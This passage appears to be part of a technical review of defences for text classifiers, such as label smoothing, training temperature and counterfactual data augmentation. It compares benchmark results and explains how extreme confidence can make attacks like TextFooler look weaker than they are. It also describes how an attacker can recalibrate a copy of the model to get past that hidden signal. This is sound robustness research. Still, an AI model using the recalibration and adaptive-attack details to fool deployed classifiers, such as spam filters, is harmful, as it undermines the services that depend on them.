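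The method does not extend to current language models either. The tests used networks with a single convolutional layer, and adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Modern classifiers are mostly transformers, such as BERT and its successors. They usually group characters into larger units before processing them, so one typo can change several units. Their standard design also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method has no constant by which to divide the margin.

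## Making the model less sure of itself, and whether the measured gains are real

Synonym lists protect only the words they contain, and certificates for character edits greatly reduce accuracy. Another group of regularisers acts on a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it predicts. These regularisers need neither a list nor a special kind of network, and they add little computation to training. In a 2025 benchmark by Wang and Lin, one of them raised a model's accuracy under attack from 7% to 42%. Much of that gain may not be real, however, because extreme confidence can hide the signal that guides an attack's search.

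### Three ways to change a model's confidence

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the logit for label $c$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. With two labels and $T = 1$, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2 gives the leading label a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993.

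Ordinary training minimises $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$. With two classes, this loss is 0.127 when the correct label's logit is 2 higher than the other's and 0.007 when it is 5 higher, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Training therefore keeps raising the model's confidence in texts that it already classifies correctly.

Label smoothing sets a limit by moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability away from the correct label and spreading it evenly over all $C$ labels:

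$$L_{\text{smooth}}=-\sum_c q_c\log p_c,\qquad q_y=1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{C},\qquad q_{c\neq y}=\frac{\varepsilon}{C}$$

With two labels and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is lowest, at 0.325, when the gap between the two logits is 2.2 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Widening the gap to 5 raises the loss to 0.507, so training now discourages the extra confidence.

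Flooding limits the loss itself. It keeps the training loss near a chosen floor $b$, the "flood level", by minimising

$$L_{\text{flood}}=|L-b|+b$$

Above the floor $b$, the flooded loss equals the ordinary loss. If $b$ is 0.1 and the ordinary loss drops to 0.06, the flooded loss is 0.14 and its gradient is reversed, so the next update pushes the ordinary loss back up. The floor usually applies to the average loss over a small batch of texts, so it only loosely limits the model's confidence on each text. For example, a batch of eight can average 0.1 with one misclassified text at a loss of 0.8 and the other seven at almost zero.

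*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a less direct defence for text classifiers, which is to train them at a high temperature. Dividing the logits by a large $T$ during training brings the probabilities closer together, and the model compensates by pushing its logits further apart. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.2 between the logits at a temperature of 1, and a gap of 22 at a temperature of 10.

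The effect on confidence therefore depends on the temperature used after training. The model's confidence is ordinary if the temperature stays at 10, but returning it to 1 turns a gap of 22 into a probability within a billionth of 1. In that case, a method meant to soften the model's predictions makes it far more confident.

### A benchmark of all-purpose defences

Wang and Lin compared defences that need no synonym list and work on any task. They used six datasets: two of short film reviews (SST2 and MR), one of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases (MRPC), one of entailment questions from science (SciTail) and two of multiple-choice questions that need common sense (SIQA and CSQA). They attacked full test sets instead of the small samples common in earlier work.

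Besides the confidence methods, the benchmark includes PGD, FreeLB and the related TAVAT, which all smooth a model by shifting its word vectors during training. Adversarial label smoothing is a variant of label smoothing, and Flooding-X adapts flooding to language models. Wang and Lin set $T$ to 10 for the temperature methods. The results below are for BERT on SST2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
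|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% |
| Training temperature | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% |
| Wang and Lin's variant (TTSO++) | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% |

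Label smoothing nearly doubled accuracy under TextFooler, though only to 12%, while the two temperature methods raised it more than sixfold. Clean accuracy with the temperature methods stayed at about 92%. In a timing test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they took only about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD took 6.3 times as long.

Other models gave similar results on SST2. The training temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 7.80% to 45.63% for RoBERTa, from 8.57% to 55.02% for DeBERTa and from 6.59% to 45.96% for BGE-M3. Neither temperature method lowered clean accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points across all the models and datasets.

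The benchmark covers only fairly small models that read a text and output a label or score. Wang and Lin left out generative models such as Llama 3, partly because the ones they tried had lower clean accuracy. But their comparison includes a 98% score on SST2 for ChatGPT-3.5 given five examples, which is higher than any of the fine-tuned models scored. Low accuracy was therefore already a weak reason to exclude the larger generative models. The results do not show how well these defences would protect generative models.

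### Where the gains shrink or reverse

RoBERTa is the only model that Wang and Lin tested on all six datasets, so its results best show how the gains vary.

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | None | PGD | Flooding-X | Label smoothing | Training temperature | TTSO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 7.80 | 8.79 | 5.44 | 11.64 | 45.63 | 48.93 |
| MR | 6.75 | 6.29 | 7.79 | 20.83 | 42.40 | 43.39 |
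| MRPC | 6.09 | 5.28 | 4.75 | 9.22 | 46.38 | 50.43 |
| SciTail | 42.80 | 43.27 | 43.32 | 45.58 | 51.27 | 53.23 |
| SIQA | 57.98 | 58.39 | 57.98 | 59.77 | 59.21 | 63.01 |
| CSQA | 48.24 | 48.01 | 47.42 | 48.48 | 49.12 | 50.89 |

The training temperature added 36 to 40 percentage points on the first three datasets, 8 on SciTail and about 1 on the two commonsense tests. On SIQA, ordinary label smoothing did slightly better than the temperature, and TAVAT, at 62.33%, did better than both.

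The gains shrink partly because the attack does less damage on these tasks, which leaves less to recover. But the temperature also recovers a smaller share of the lost accuracy. On SST2, TextFooler lowered the undefended model's accuracy by 86 points, and the temperature recovered 44% of that loss. It recovered 17% of the loss on SciTail and 9% on SIQA.

Flooding helped BERT a little under both attacks on all four classification datasets, but it often reduced RoBERTa's accuracy. On SST2, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 7.80% to 5.44% under TextFooler and from 31.52% to 29.65% under TextBugger. Wang and Lin suggest that keeping the loss above a floor stops the model from learning fine distinctions, and that flooding treats all examples alike. Another reason may be that flooding only loosely limits the loss on individual texts, so a model with an average loss of 0.1 can still be extremely confident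 about most of the batch.

Label smoothing was more reliable. It raised accuracy under both attacks for every model on every classification dataset. The gain under TextFooler ranged from half a point (BGE-M3 on MRPC) to 14 points (RoBERTa on MR). *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) had reported that smoothing makes pretrained language models more robust on various tasks, even when the test texts come from a different domain. That study covered only word-level attacks and left open why smoothing helps.

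### A temperature rule described in two ways

In TTSO++, Wang and Lin replace the fixed temperature with one that depends on how uncertain the model is about each text:

$$T=T_{\text{base}}+\alpha H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every label the same probability. The base temperature is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

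Wang and Lin explain this rule in two contradictory ways. When they introduce the method, they write that uncertain predictions can get a lower temperature, to sharpen them, and confident ones a higher temperature. In their discussion of the results, they write the opposite. The formula matches the discussion, because $\alpha$ is positive and the temperature therefore rises with entropy.

The rule hardly changes the temperature. With two labels, entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the temperature always lies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ still beat the fixed temperature in all 34 comparisons of accuracy under attack, by between 0.1 and 4.1 points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent lead, but Wang and Lin report no spread between training runs. It is also hard to see why a temperature change of at most 3.5% would matter much, and nothing in the formula explains a lead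 of four points. The main result to account for is the jump that both temperature methods share.

### How high confidence hides the search signal

TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how far the model's confidence falls when each one is removed. If the confidence doesn't visibly change, these measurements can't guide the search, even if the model is easy to fool.

Computer arithmetic can cause this on its own. Models often store probabilities in single precision, a number format that holds about seven significant digits. The largest number below 1 that it can represent is about 0.99999994. Suppose a review has a logit gap of 20 and replacing one word reduces the gap to 18:

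| | Original review | After replacing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 20 | 18 |
| Exact probability | 0.999999998 | 0.999999985 |
| Probability in single precision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap divided by 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Probability after dividing | 0.881 | 0.858 |

The replacement has removed a tenth of the margin, but the attack measures a confidence of 1.0 both before and after it, so there is no basis for keeping the edit. Dividing the logits by 10 makes the change in confidence visible. It doesn't change the predicted label, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order. An attacker can therefore search for edits on a rescaled copy of the model and use them against the original, which will make the same mistakes.

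The original output retains some of the signal. Single precision stores very small numbers accurately, so the probability of the wrong label still rises from 0.000000002 to 0.000000015. An attack that used this probability instead of the confidence would find the word without rescaling.

### Attacking before and after recalibration

Raina and colleagues showed that the problem affects real attacks. They trained DeBERTa on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the collection that Wang and Lin call MR, and changed only the temperature at test time. A temperature far below 1 made the model overconfident, and one far above 1 made it underconfident. The model's prediction for any text stayed the same, so its true vulnerability was unchanged.

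Raising the average confidence from 97% to 99.98% increased accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. On a news-topic dataset, the same change increased accuracy under attack from 31.6% to 84.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 93.8%. Someone looking only at these scores would conclude that the defence had nearly solved the problem.

To remove the illusion, Raina and colleagues recalibrated the models before attacking them. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Their simpler method finds the temperature at which the model gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels for a set of texts. The attack then uses the recalibrated copy to search for manipulated texts, and the original model classifies the texts it finds.

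The second method chooses the temperature that makes an attack most successful on a separate set of texts. It takes much longer, and its many similar queries might alert the owner of an online service. The simpler method needs only the model's outputs for ordinary texts.

| Model | Average confidence | TextFooler, before → after | DeepWordBug, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 17.8% → 17.8% | 20.1% → 20.1% |
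| Same model, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Same model, made underconfident | 50.00007% | 21.0% → 17.8% | 32.2% → 22.0% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

*Accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes before and after recalibration. The underconfident model needed the second method.*

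In the last three rows, any concealment was unintentional. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training from image recognition. Raina and colleagues analysed its components and traced its overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size. Updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, so keeping them large probably lets the gaps between logits continue growing. Adding this step to ordinary training or PGD also made the model overconfident. PGD without the step scored 19.9% both before and after recalibration.

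An implementation detail tripled the measured robustness without making the model meaningfully harder to fool, which is troubling for anyone who reads defence papers. Readers could not have detected this from clean accuracy, which stayed between 87.9% and 89.0% for every model in the table.

Raina and colleagues also checked how extreme confidence affects the search. They ranked the words in each review by their apparent importance to TextFooler, once for the ordinary model and once for the overconfident copy. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They attribute this to noisy signals, but rounding, which they do not discuss, is a natural explanation. With two labels, a larger gap between their scores always means a higher probability, whatever the temperature, so the two rankings would be the same if the computer stored the probabilities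 exactly.

Rounding might also explain why underconfidence hid less. At an average confidence of 50.00007%, single precision can still distinguish about a dozen values between 50% and that average, which leaves small differences in confidence that can guide a search.

A weak check can miss that a gain in robustness is illusory. For the underconfident model, the simpler recalibration left accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack at 31.5%, and only the second method lowered it to 22.0%. Platt scaling, another technique, gave erratic results and sometimes made the models look even more robust. Reusing texts that had fooled the ordinary model was also too weak a test, because DDi-AT still classified 52.5% of the TextFooler texts correctly.

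The same experiments independently tested ASCC, which had done well in Dong and colleagues' own tests, where the attacks and the defence shared a synonym list. On Rotten Tomatoes, where TextFooler used its own substitutes, DeBERTa trained with ASCC scored 15.1%, slightly below the undefended model's 17.8%. The model and the reviews also differed from those in the earlier tests, but the result adds to the doubt about defences that depend on a list.

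### What a high training temperature adds

Raina and colleagues recommend a high training temperature because some of its benefit remains after recalibration. Training DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200 raised its accuracy after recalibration under all four attacks they tried, while its accuracy on clean text fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

| Attack | Temperature 1, recalibrated | Temperature 200, recalibrated | Temperature 200, not recalibrated |
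|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (word swaps) | 32.4% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 18.8% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| PWWS (word swaps) | 21.4% | 31.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 21.1% | 35.2% | 67.2% |

The gains of 3 to 14 points are useful for a change that takes one line of code and needs no examples of attacks. But without recalibration, the gain under TextFooler would have looked like 38 points, when only 8 of those were real. Gradient normalisation, which these models also used, may have contributed to the other 30. It doesn't explain the real gain, because a model trained at a temperature of 200 without it also scored 26.9% after recalibration.

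Raina and colleagues suggest that pushing the logits apart protects a model by moving each text further from the decision boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 200 increases the margin and the sensitivity by the same factor, just as halving the toy classifier's weights and threshold reduced both. The gain is real only if margins grow faster than sensitivity.

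A high temperature might achieve this by changing which texts influence training. At a temperature of 1, a text's pull on its logit gap is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. A text with a gap of 5 therefore has about 1% of the pull of a text on the decision boundary. At a temperature of 200, it has 99%. Texts that would otherwise have had little effect then continue to influence training, which may improve their margins. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

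Results on other datasets were less encouraging. The table shows DeBERTa's recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 or 20 | Temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 18.8% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 5.4% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 20.7% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 38.8% | 43.9% | 35.6% |
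| Emotions on Twitter | 6.5% | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| News topics (AGNews), all training texts | 29.5% | 23.5% | not tested |
| News topics (AGNews), 10,000 training texts | 32.3% | 38.3% | 30.3% |

On the full news collection, a higher temperature made the model easier to fool under all four attacks. When the model was trained on about a tenth of the texts, a moderate temperature made it harder to fool. Raina and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. Several other changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. On MRPC, the standard deviation between runs was four to six points at temperatures of 1 and 10. On the Twitter data, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack to 11.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 92.7% to 85.7%.

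The best temperature on a given dataset was similar for all four attacks. A developer with only one kind of attack can therefore use it to choose the temperature and reasonably expect that choice to work against the others.

### Did the benchmark recalibrate?

Wang and Lin do not report recalibrating any model before attacking it, in either the main text or the appendices. They cite Raina and colleagues on the illusion of robustness, and they credit the training temperature with counteracting it. But a high training temperature can itself produce the illusion, as the gap between 56.6% and 26.8% on Rotten Tomatoes shows.

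Both groups trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on those reviews at a temperature of 10 and attacked the models using TextFooler's default settings, so their results can be compared.

| Accuracy under TextFooler, temperature 1 → 10 | Wang and Lin, no recalibration reported | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% → 35.3% | 21.0% → 25.9% |
| RoBERTa | 6.8% → 42.4% | 17.0% → 22.0% |
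| DeBERTa | 9.9% → 47.8% | 18.8% → 23.2% |

The gains are 31 to 38 points without reported recalibration and 4 to 5 points with it, which strongly suggests that most of the benchmark improvement isn't real. This isn't proof, because the undefended models' scores also differ widely, from 4% to 10% in one study and from 17% to 21% in the other. The two groups' training or attack set-ups must differ in some way that the papers don't make clear, so subtracting one gain from the other would give a false sense of precision.

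Wang and Lin also do not report the temperature they used during testing, and describe the scaling only as part of training. If they kept the temperature at 10, confidence would have been ordinary and the attacks would have had their usual signal. If they returned it to 1, texts classified with 90% confidence in training would have had logit gaps of around 22, well beyond the point where single precision rounds the confidence to 1.0.

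Some of the benchmark's other figures are also consistent with the defence hiding the signal that guides attacks. The training temperature raised the average number of queries TextBugger made against BERT on SST2 from 41 to 96, while label smoothing raised it only to 45. The temperature helped least on the commonsense tests, where TextFooler needed only 12 to 16 queries. An attack that can try most of the available edits in a few queries depends less on guidance. Real robustness could produce the same pattern, though, and only a new run with recalibration would show which explanation is right.

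Label smoothing is less open to this objection. With the settings Wang and Lin tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, a two-label model that fits its targets has logit gaps between 1.1 and 2.9. Rounding does not matter at such small gaps, and rescaling them would not change the order of the attack's candidates. Label smoothing's gains of a few points on the film reviews may therefore be more trustworthy than the 35-point gain from the temperature. Neither group tested label smoothing with recalibration.

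### Attacks designed for the defence

Recalibration is an adaptive attack. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the defender must fully specify the defence before the attacker begins, and if the defender changes it, the attacker may try again. That paper studied image classifiers whose defences blocked the gradients that attacks relied on, and extreme confidence has much the same effect on attacks on text.

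Designers can test a defence with adaptive attacks and still miss its weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and got around all of them. No single strategy worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. Someone has to work out how each defence interferes with an attack and adjust the attack accordingly.

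That conclusion also applies to recalibration, which removes one known obstacle to the attack but leaves TextFooler with the same synonyms and the same word-by-word search. The 26.8% that remained at a temperature of 200 is therefore an upper limit on what would remain under a better attack. Retraining the attackers, as Chen and colleagues did in 2026 to test PACT, addresses a different weakness and would not by itself correct for overconfidence.

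Attackers can also combine methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them. Wang and Lin report each attack separately. With TTSO++ on SST2, BERT classified 43.27% of reviews correctly under TextFooler and 53.27% under TextBugger. An attacker who could try both would leave at most 43.27% classified correctly. That figure would fall to 4.78% if the two attacks fooled BERT on as few of the same reviews as possible.

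Hiding a model's confidence may still have some practical value, since not every spammer will recalibrate the model. A service could get the same protection more simply, without retraining, by returning only the label. But attacks that need only the predicted label have existed since at least 2021, and they still work if the service withholds the probability or changes it without changing the label.

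## Varied training text made without an attacker in mind

The other remedy changes the training text, whereas temperature and label smoothing change only how a model learns from it. PACT's results favoured varied text, but its makers built the pool of rewrites with headline attacks in mind, and some of the rewrites came from attack programs. Developers usually get varied training data in other ways. They collect more examples, edit existing ones by rule, pay people to revise them, or start from a model already trained on a large part of the web. If this kind of variety made classifiers harder to manipulate, defenders would not have to guess how an attacker works.

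### Why robustness can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect more data to help. In the paper's simplest model, one training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for accuracy under attack grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

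Each example in the model is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, with a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\theta,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

One class scatters around the point $\theta$ and the other around $-\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the amount of scatter in each number. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from examples. The attacker may shift every number in a new example by up to $\epsilon$.

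Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. A simple learner takes a single training example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is the right value plus noise about five times as large. Even so, a new example scores about 10,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the new example, so most of it cancels out when the 10,000 products are summed, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

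An attacker who knows the weights can shift each number in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects all add up. A shift of 0.5 per number, a tenth of the ordinary scatter, lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and most of that sum is noise.

| Training examples averaged | Typical score before the attack | Fall caused by the attack | Score after the attack |
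|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$, so averaging 100 examples makes the noise ten times smaller and leaves the attacker much less to exploit. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. But when $\sigma$ grows as fast as $d^{1/4}$, keeping the noise at a fixed level takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$.

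Schmidt and colleagues prove that a better learning algorithm can't avoid this, because any classifier trained on fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples gets about half of the attacked examples wrong. So few examples leave $\theta$ uncertain, and the best estimate of it stays close to zero. The attacker subtracts that estimate from new positive examples and adds it to new negative ones, which makes the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only the training examples. The attack uses only the training data, so it works on every classifier trained on that data.

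The theorem concerns the quantity of data, with every example drawn independently from the same two clouds. A reworded copy of an old review is not an independent example, so the theorem does not show that data augmentation helps. Copies can still help if the rule that produces them adds information that the original examples lacked, such as which words are synonyms.

Experiments on images fit the theory. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack. On CIFAR10, a smaller collection of images of everyday objects, an adversarially trained network classified its training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Without an attack, it got about 87% of test images right.

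### The form of the data matters too

The extra data is not always necessary. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every number exactly 1 or −1. Rounding can then undo any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough.

Text is also made of separate symbols. Its only equivalent to rounding is spelling correction, which can undo typos but not synonym swaps.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered images without changing the task. They pushed the pixel values of the CIFAR10 photographs towards their extremes, then trained and tested networks on the altered photographs. At a fairly strong setting, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. Their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, while networks with ordinary training lost almost no clean accuracy.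 Softening the edges of handwritten digits made robustness harder to achieve. Even changing the brightness of the photographs affected the results.

Ding and colleagues tested whether pure black-and-white digits are more robust because their extreme pixel values put the classes further apart, so that a shift of the same size matters less. They reduced the contrast until the classes were as close together as in a softened set. The reduced-contrast digits still scored 98.6% for robustness, against 91.3% for the softened ones. The researchers found no single property of the data that accounts for the differences.

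Ding and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that a robustness score measured on one dataset will hold on another, even when the model, the defence and the task stay the same. It is not direct evidence about data diversity, because they did not vary how diverse the images were.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, directly tested general-purpose augmentation for text. They collected 41 automatic edits and sorted them by their effect on the label. Contracting "What is the matter?" to "What's the matter?" does not change the sentiment. Changing "I love pizza" to "I hate pizza" reverses it, and because the edit follows a known rule, software can relabel the sentence without human help. The sorting depends on the task, since the pizza edit changes the sentiment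 but not the topic.

Other edits mix two texts and split the label in proportion. If a mixed text has 30 words from an article on surfing and 70 from one on machine learning, its label becomes 30% surfing and 70% machine learning. A targeted version mixes texts from the classes the model confuses most during training, for example science and business.

Edits that must keep the label have to stay close to the original text, while edits that can change the label can range more widely and so add more variety. Harel-Canada and colleagues also suggest that mixed texts fill the space between classes and push the decision boundary towards the middle of it, which would widen the margins. Splitting a mixed text's label between classes also discourages extreme confidence, much as label smoothing does, so any benefit may come partly from regularisation.

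The robustness test used BERT models trained on ten examples per class, expanded thirtyfold by augmentation. It compared 11 ways of preparing the training data, including no augmentation, on three topic datasets and three sentiment datasets. TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug each attacked 100 texts per model.

Harel-Canada and colleagues report that augmentation improved robustness in 12 configurations, 11 of which involved label-changing edits. Their results table seems to contain 13 improvements, with label-keeping edits best in two. The larger problem is that they compare the best result of each kind, when seven methods used only label-changing edits and two used only label-keeping ones. With more attempts, the label-changing group would often have the best result by chance.

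That advantage disappears when all methods are counted. Label-changing methods lowered the attack's success rate in 32 of 126 comparisons with the unaugmented model (25%), and label-keeping methods did so in 12 of 36 (33%). In most comparisons, augmentation of either kind made the classifier no harder to fool, and often made it easier.

The averages over the three attacks also differ greatly between the two tasks.

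| Training data | Attack success, topic datasets | Attack success, sentiment datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 60% | 45% |
| Two random label-keeping edits | 56% | 52% |
| Two random label-changing edits | 62% | 62% |
| Targeted mixing, texts joined end to end | 59% | 49% |
| Targeted mixing, sentences shuffled | 52% | 78% |

Targeted mixing with shuffled sentences lowered the attacks' success rate in all nine tests on topic classification and raised it in all nine on sentiment classification. On Yelp reviews, all ten augmentation methods made the classifier easier to fool under every attack.

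Augmentation made the sentiment classifiers more accurate on clean text. On long film reviews from IMDB, shuffled mixing raised clean accuracy from 64.7% to 79.7%, the highest of any method, but the success rate of the DeepWordBug attack rose from 25% to 91%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough accuracy under attack of 49% before augmentation and 7% after it.

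One possible reason is that the unaugmented model had learned very little from its 20 reviews. It is hard to change the output of a classifier that gives nearly every text the same label, as with the one that always outputs "positive". Augmentation would then have made the model's output depend more on the words in a review, which the attacks could change. Harel-Canada and colleagues leave the question open. They attacked only models trained on ten examples per class, so the results may not apply to classifiers trained on thousands.

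### The smallest edit that reverses a label

People can make more careful edits than rules can. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Researchers call the combined originals and revisions counterfactually augmented data.

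Such pairs should stop a classifier from learning false cues, which are words that happen to occur with a label in the training data without being the reason for it. Suppose 80 of the 100 training reviews that mention "horror" are negative. A classifier can then reduce its errors by treating the word as a sign of a negative review. If workers revise all 100 to reverse their labels but leave "horror" in place, the word appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, and only the words that the workers changed still predict the label. A manipulator would then gain nothing by removing "horror".

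The benefit against manipulation is indirect, however. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) points out that label-keeping edits train a model not to overreact, while label-reversing edits train it to react when it should. Adversarial text manipulation exploits overreaction, and training on a label-reversing edit such as "worst" to "wildest" does not bring the weights of "good" and "amazing" closer together.

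In the first results, an LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly and 55.7% of revised ones. When trained on originals and revisions together, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the revisions correctly. But the combined training set was twice as large, and the revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews. A fairer test would keep the number of training examples fixed and test on text from elsewhere.

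Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test on a version of textual entailment that also asks whether the second sentence contradicts the first. They trained RoBERTa on 8,300 examples, 1,700 of them originals and the rest workers' revisions. For comparison, they trained it separately on 8,300 ordinary examples and on the 1,700 originals alone. The test sentences came from ten other sources of text.

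Adding the revisions to the training data gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the same number of ordinary examples. The revisions also added less variety, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. In PACT's comparison of equal-sized pools, the less diverse ones generally did worse.

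One of their tests resembles an attack. It adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change whether that sentence follows from the first. The model trained with revisions did worse on this test than both of the others, so adding about 6,600 examples had made it easier to fool than training on the originals alone. The failure is more telling because the phrase was fixed in advance, whereas an attacker could search for a more damaging one.

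### Narrow edits teach narrow lessons

Joshi and He attribute both failures to the limited range of the edits. For example, a picture caption describes two children eating pizza, and a worker turns the true statement "the two children are eating" into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". The pair teaches the model that the verb matters. But "two" appears once with each label, like "horror" in the film reviews, so the model also learns to ignore the number. It then misses the contradiction if a test sentence has "three children" instead. The model can't tell from the data whether a word is a false cue or a real one that no worker edited.

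They prove a version of this for a linear model with several real cues and one group of false ones, where the editors change only some of the real cues. Under the paper's assumptions, which make the false cues as strong as all the real ones together, augmentation increases the error unless the edited cues account for at least about 77% of the real signal.

To test the idea on real data, they sorted workers' edits to entailment examples by type. They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time and tested it on every type.

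| Training examples | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| With word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the other three in the table. Training on whole-phrase replacements generalised better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others.

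Joshi and He also kept the total at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit after another. Accuracy on text from other sources rose as the types became more varied, further evidence that diversity helps when quantity is fixed. Collecting more of the workers' edits helped much less. Augmented data beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because later edits repeated the kinds already there. With the full set, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on text from other sources, against 73.8% with the same amount of ordinary data. The weaker BERT scored about the same with either kind of data.

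Their analysis also explains why the augmented model scored lower than the ordinary one, 49.6% against 57.5%, on sentences with "and false is not true" added. The editing was supposed to remove false cues, but workers often wrote contradictions by adding "not" or "no", so the revised data linked negation with contradiction even more strongly than the original data had.

In one exception to this pattern, training with word replacements on yes-or-no questions about a passage improved accuracy on all four of the other edit types tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples came from the edited set, so the model still saw plenty of ordinary variety. When Joshi and He trained on larger amounts of edited questions, accuracy on an outside collection fell.

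None of these experiments used an adaptive attack, but an adaptive attacker could exploit this failure. Such an attacker looks for the kind of change the model handles worst, and training on a few kinds of edit can make the model handle other kinds worse than it did before.

### Letting a language model write the variety

Newer methods replace the workers and the fixed rules with language models, which can write many more kinds of sentence at little cost. *SALAD* (2025) has a language model write counterfactual examples and adds contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to represent some texts as similar and others as different. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference Models* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) combines the same two ideas for entailment and reports better accuracy on both revised and ordinary examples.

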